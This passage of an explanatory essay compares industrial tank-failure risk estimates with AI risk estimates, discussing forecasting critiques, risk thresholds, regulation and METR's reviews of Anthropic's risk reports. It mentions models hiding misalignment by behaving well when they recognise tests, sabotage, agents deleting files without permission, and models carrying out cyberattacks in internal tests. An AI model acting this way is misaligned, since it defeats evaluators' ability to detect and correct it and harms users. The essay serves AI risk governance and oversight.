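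A rating such as "low" avoids false precision because it gives no figure for others to copy, but it also makes disagreement hard to find. One reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and both can agree with the rating while their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. If the developer gave even a broad range, such as between one in a thousand and one in a hundred a year, a critic could argue that it was wrong.

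### Counted, modelled or judged

The labels used earlier for failure frequencies fit the AI figures fairly well.

| Figure | Kind | Range published with it | Can a reader trace the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102 million a year from one kind of ransomware attack, without AI | Modelled from some counts and many judgements | Yes, for each input | Yes, step by step |
| $103 million a year for the same attack, with AI | Modelled from simulated experts' answers | Yes, $8.8 million to $1.7 billion | Yes |
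| 30 to 35 per cent chance of making malware with AI | Judged | Yes, with the individual answers | Mostly, but not the 25 per cent baseline |
| 0.3 per cent yearly risk of an epidemic (46 experts) | Judged | Only for the median | Yes, the panel's size and make-up |
| 0.3 per cent risk of an outbreak (77 respondents) | Judged | Yes, the quartiles | Yes, the panel's size and make-up |
| 5.2 per cent of novices succeeding with AI | Counted | Only a test of the difference between groups | Yes |
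| 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2100 with rapid progress | Judged | No, medians only | Partly, without the number of answers |
| Automated Coder by mid-2028 | Modelled from measurements and judgement | Medians for individual authors | Yes, with the reasons for each change |
| "Low" risk from misalignment | Judged | None | The developer's own assessment |

The only figure based purely on counting measures the skill of novices in a laboratory, which is one component of a risk. SaferAI's baseline contains more real data than the others, including ransom payments and the share of break-ins through software flaws, but connecting these data requires so many assumptions that the result is mostly judgement.

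These figures are much easier to check than the Dutch vessel frequency. An engineer cannot find out why the COVO analysts divided by ten, but someone who doubts SaferAI's ten gangs can change the 40 per cent to 83 and recalculate the total in a minute. Readers can find the weak step without thirty years of archive work, and the researchers say they publish exact numbers partly so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements.

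### Incidents without an exposure

Records of past incidents could in principle replace some of this judgement, as surveys of tanks did. Murray and colleagues mention a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that drew on more than 12,000 incidents. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the vessel-year. One could divide the count by the number of users, conversations, hours of work by AI agents, or models in service, and each choice gives a different rate and possibly a different trend. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per use would fall by a third although the harm had doubled. Rates of cybercrime without AI also depend heavily on the unit counted. One source that SaferAI consulted reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over the 3,000 people thought to be carrying out the attacks, that is more than 160,000 attempts each, so the figure very probably includes every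 phishing email or automated scan. SaferAI's model assumes 200 attempts a year for a gang of ten.

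## Whether AI risk estimates should decide anything

Under Dutch law, a calculated risk of one in a million determines whether anyone may build a house near a tank. No law uses an estimate of AI risk this way. Some researchers think no government should, because nobody can show that the estimates are any good. Others answer that companies and governments already act on unstated guesses about the same risks, and that it would be better to write the guesses down.

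### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the use of such figures in public policy, but not to forecasting as research or to its private use by companies. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that citing a probability does not explain the restriction unless somebody can show where the probability came from.

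Insurers can base their estimates on past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of accident records, which is good enough for setting premiums. Human extinction through AI has no reference class, or set of similar past events to count. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating whether a company will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

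Nobody has seen a huge asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and have a reliable physical model, relating an impact's energy to its frequency, that lets them extrapolate to large ones. No comparable model exists for AI, so estimates rest on forecasters' judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the top quarter of AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

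Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster without data or a model cannot earn trust on rare disasters through a good record. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates every risk smaller than that. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the usual scoring rules, or a trillion under another common one, before the first forecaster was 95 per cent likely to have the better score.

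These numbers are enormous partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary ones hides a difference that affects only one question in a hundred. An analyst who checks the rare forecasts separately needs far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts look too high, because the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, if they were right. Analysts can therefore detect exaggeration wherever they can ask about a few hundred comparable rare events. Extinction has no comparable events, so the objection holds there, but it is weaker for smaller harms such as cyberattacks on individual firms.

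Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and one common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure across a wide range of estimates therefore does best by reporting a figure near the top. For example, someone who thinks 0.01 and 1 per cent are equally likely to be right should report the average, about 0.5 per cent. A government that cares about the expected number of deaths should use that average too, so this is less of a fault than it seems.

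The essay is weakest at the end, where Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented, this is itself a judgement about the quantity they say nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk levels and do no harm if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. A policy modest enough for a negligible risk may be much too weak for a risk of 10 per cent, and choosing between a modest policy and a strong one requires some view of the odds.

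### The case for writing the number down

Anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state it. Defenders of numerical estimates therefore prefer a number, which others can dispute and later check, to a word such as "low", which hides the same judgement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how verbal risk estimates can conceal information. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious and general tendency, undetected by testers, for a model to pursue wrong aims, is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support this. Anthropic judges such misalignment unlikely based on experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely based on experience with deliberately bad training, somewhat unlikely based on how it trained these particular models, and unlikely based on tests of the finished models.

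The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims beneath it, which is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means one in five and "somewhat unlikely" one in three, and that each claim starts from even odds. Four independent claims would bring the probability down to about one in 65. But if the same blind spot affects all four, for example because a misaligned model would behave well whenever anyone was looking, the probability stays near one in five. Readers cannot tell from "very unlikely" how much independence Anthropic's analysts assumed, though the analysts may have thought carefully about it. If the analysts gave a number for each claim, readers could work it out.

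Changes in wording are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its two risk reports of 2026, according to a blog post on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents, including one in which three of the company's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The change in rating could mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

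People can interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Experts were bewildered, since most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 15 per cent chance of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That is a fair description of the 15 per cent, but Khan's remark also shows why giving a number can be useful. If she had said only that the risk was low, nobody would have noticed how much her idea of "low" differed from the experts'.

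### Letting estimates inform a limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI take a position between the two. They distinguish three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Dutch planners use this third kind.

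Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. American aviation rules allow failures that would bring down an aircraft no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 100 in a million and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies first decide how much risk is too much, then use models of how harm could occur to find the capability at which the risk would pass that level. Companies would then decide about each product mainly by testing for that capability. They would use the uncertain risk estimate once, to set the limit, and base everyday decisions on tests, which are more reliable. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether plants in general need a new requirement.

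They give several reasons for having a risk threshold. A company that fixes the acceptable level in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets the company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly, which it may not do if it picks a capability limit for each by feel.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main argument against using AI risk estimates to decide anything, which is that the estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company can use the uncertainty in the method to reach the result it wants, with what they call "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one can aim for a particular total. The danger is greater for AI than it was for Dutch tanks,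 whose failure frequency predated the legal limit, because an AI company that estimates its own risk knows which result would delay its product.

Even with a good estimate, someone would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' limits for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. It also matters which risks a limit covers. American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that applied a separate 1 per cent limit to each of 24 independent kinds of AI risk could meet every limit and still have a 21 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

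Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform decisions without determining them, and this is where their proposal is most open to abuse. Under it, a company could find that its capability limit allows too much risk and keep the limit anyway, because it doubts the estimate or values the benefits. As a safeguard, they suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to carry out more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to refuse permission. The estimate would then start a procedure controlled by someone other than its author, which seems a suitable use for a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

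A very rough estimate can show whether a risk exceeds a limit if the limit lies far outside the estimate's range. If the plausible range for a yearly risk runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the limit is 1 in a million, the lowest value is already 100 times too high, and better data would probably not change the answer. Precision matters when the range includes the limit, as the COVO range did.

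### What the rules ask for

The rules in force or under discussion in 2026 mostly ask companies to consider probability but not to state a figure. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which 16 companies signed, required thresholds for intolerable risk but let each company define them by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the circumstances of use. The EU's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose models to take into account "their severity and probability".

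The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each serious risk, but they may express the result in numbers, ranges or words such as "moderate". They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by assigning it to a tier based on what the model can do. They may also use risk estimates, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

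California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and apply capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

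| Rule | What it requires | Must anyone state a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch law on housing near plants | Calculated individual risk of no more than 1 cpm | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds of the company's own choosing | No |
| EU code of practice | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework with capability thresholds | No |

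Lawmakers have set exact thresholds for things that are easy to count. The AI Act presumes that a model is risky enough for extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶. These thresholds avoid false precision about risk, but they only decide which companies must follow the rules. The companies still judge for themselves how much risk to accept.

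Company frameworks can also change faster than laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

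They also disagreed about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to The Next Web in October 2026, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this was an enormously high bar. Nobody can say how high it is, because a judge would have to decide, with no figure to go by, whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster within a year counts as imminent.

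### METR's audit of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have begun to check company ratings. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it published a review of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

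Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

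The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating. Limited capability is the first protection to disappear, because the company is trying to make its models more capable. A "low" rating that depends on it needs to be reassessed with every new model, while one that depended on good monitoring might last longer.

The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned before any tests, and the tests find nothing. The chance falls to about 0.5 per cent if the tests would catch nine in ten such models, but only to about 3.6 per cent if they would catch three in ten. How much a clean result lowers the risk estimate therefore depends on how sensitive the tests are. METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, because a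 model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations.

The same report contains a rare case of a number used as a limit. It said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

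Nobody can measure the acceleration of research to within 2 per cent, so reporting which side of the line it fell on was false precision, even though the statement was literally true. The same problem arises with a Dutch house a few metres outside the risk contour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Stating a number still helped, because METR would have had much less to dispute if Anthropic had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration.

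The public cannot repeat METR's check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. The evidence is on record, unlike the reason for the Dutch division by ten, but readers have to trust the few people who have seen it.

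Access does not remove the need for judgement either. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this rating, and warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. Cooke designed the test questions in his classical model to address this problem.

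### How far the comparison with vessels holds

Engineers who estimate how often tanks burst and analysts who estimate AI risk both have very few events to count, but the engineers have far more operating experience to draw on. The record for small LPG tanks covers 679 million tank-years. If 20 advanced models had each been in service for a year and a half without a catastrophe, the total would be 30 model-years, and the formula for zero failures would give a 95 per cent upper limit of 10 per cent per model-year. Those 30 model-years would also mix systems that differ from one another far more than a steam boiler differs from a propane tank.

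Both groups therefore rely on evidence from other systems. Anthropic's claim that experience with earlier models makes hidden misalignment unlikely in new ones is like using steam vessels to predict the failures of storage tanks, and the report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. RIVM's treatment of hydrogen pipelines is a better example because it states limits on pressure and temperature. An AI company could state how much more capable a model may become before experience with its predecessor no longer counts as evidence.

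People want usable risk figures in both engineering and AI, but engineers have more to base them on. They can model how cracks spread in steel, and they can rely on a proof test because a tank cannot behave differently when someone is testing it. AI analysts have no accepted theory of why models fail, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Steel storage tanks have changed slowly. A failure rate from the 1970s may be wrong by a factor of ten for a modern tank, but engineers can still reasonably debate the size of the error. AI models change faster, and a count of their failures may describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn. Fixing an input for five years, as the Dutch did, would make an AI risk estimate useless, so a limit on AI risk would need an expiry date.

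Unlike corrosion, criminals look for the firm with the weakest security. When a company blocks one kind of attack, criminals try another, and a successful method spreads to other gangs. This breaks both assumptions behind the Poisson formula, a constant rate and independent failures. Past attacks are still useful evidence, but a long period without attacks is weaker evidence of safety than a long period without tank failures.

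A planner who does not know how often a tank fails can still protect people by keeping houses away from it. Limiting who uses an AI model and what it can access gives some similar protection, but a released model may serve people everywhere, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that a threshold for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. If the failure frequency assumed for a tank is five times too low, the residents of a few streets face more risk than the law intends, whereas an equally wrong figure for a model in worldwide use could affect far more people.

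AI developers can run the same model on millions of test tasks, whereas nobody can run a tank for a million years. For ordinary errors, where the model has no reason to behave differently when watched and no attacker is involved, developers can therefore replace judgement with counting much more easily than the chemical industry could. If an AI agent deletes a user's files without permission in none of 3 million realistic runs, the rate is below one in a million runs with 95 per cent confidence. At a hundred million tasks a day, that would still allow up to a hundred such deletions daily, so the test may have to be larger. More runs add much less for sabotage by a model that recognises its tests, or for an attack that nobody has yet tried.
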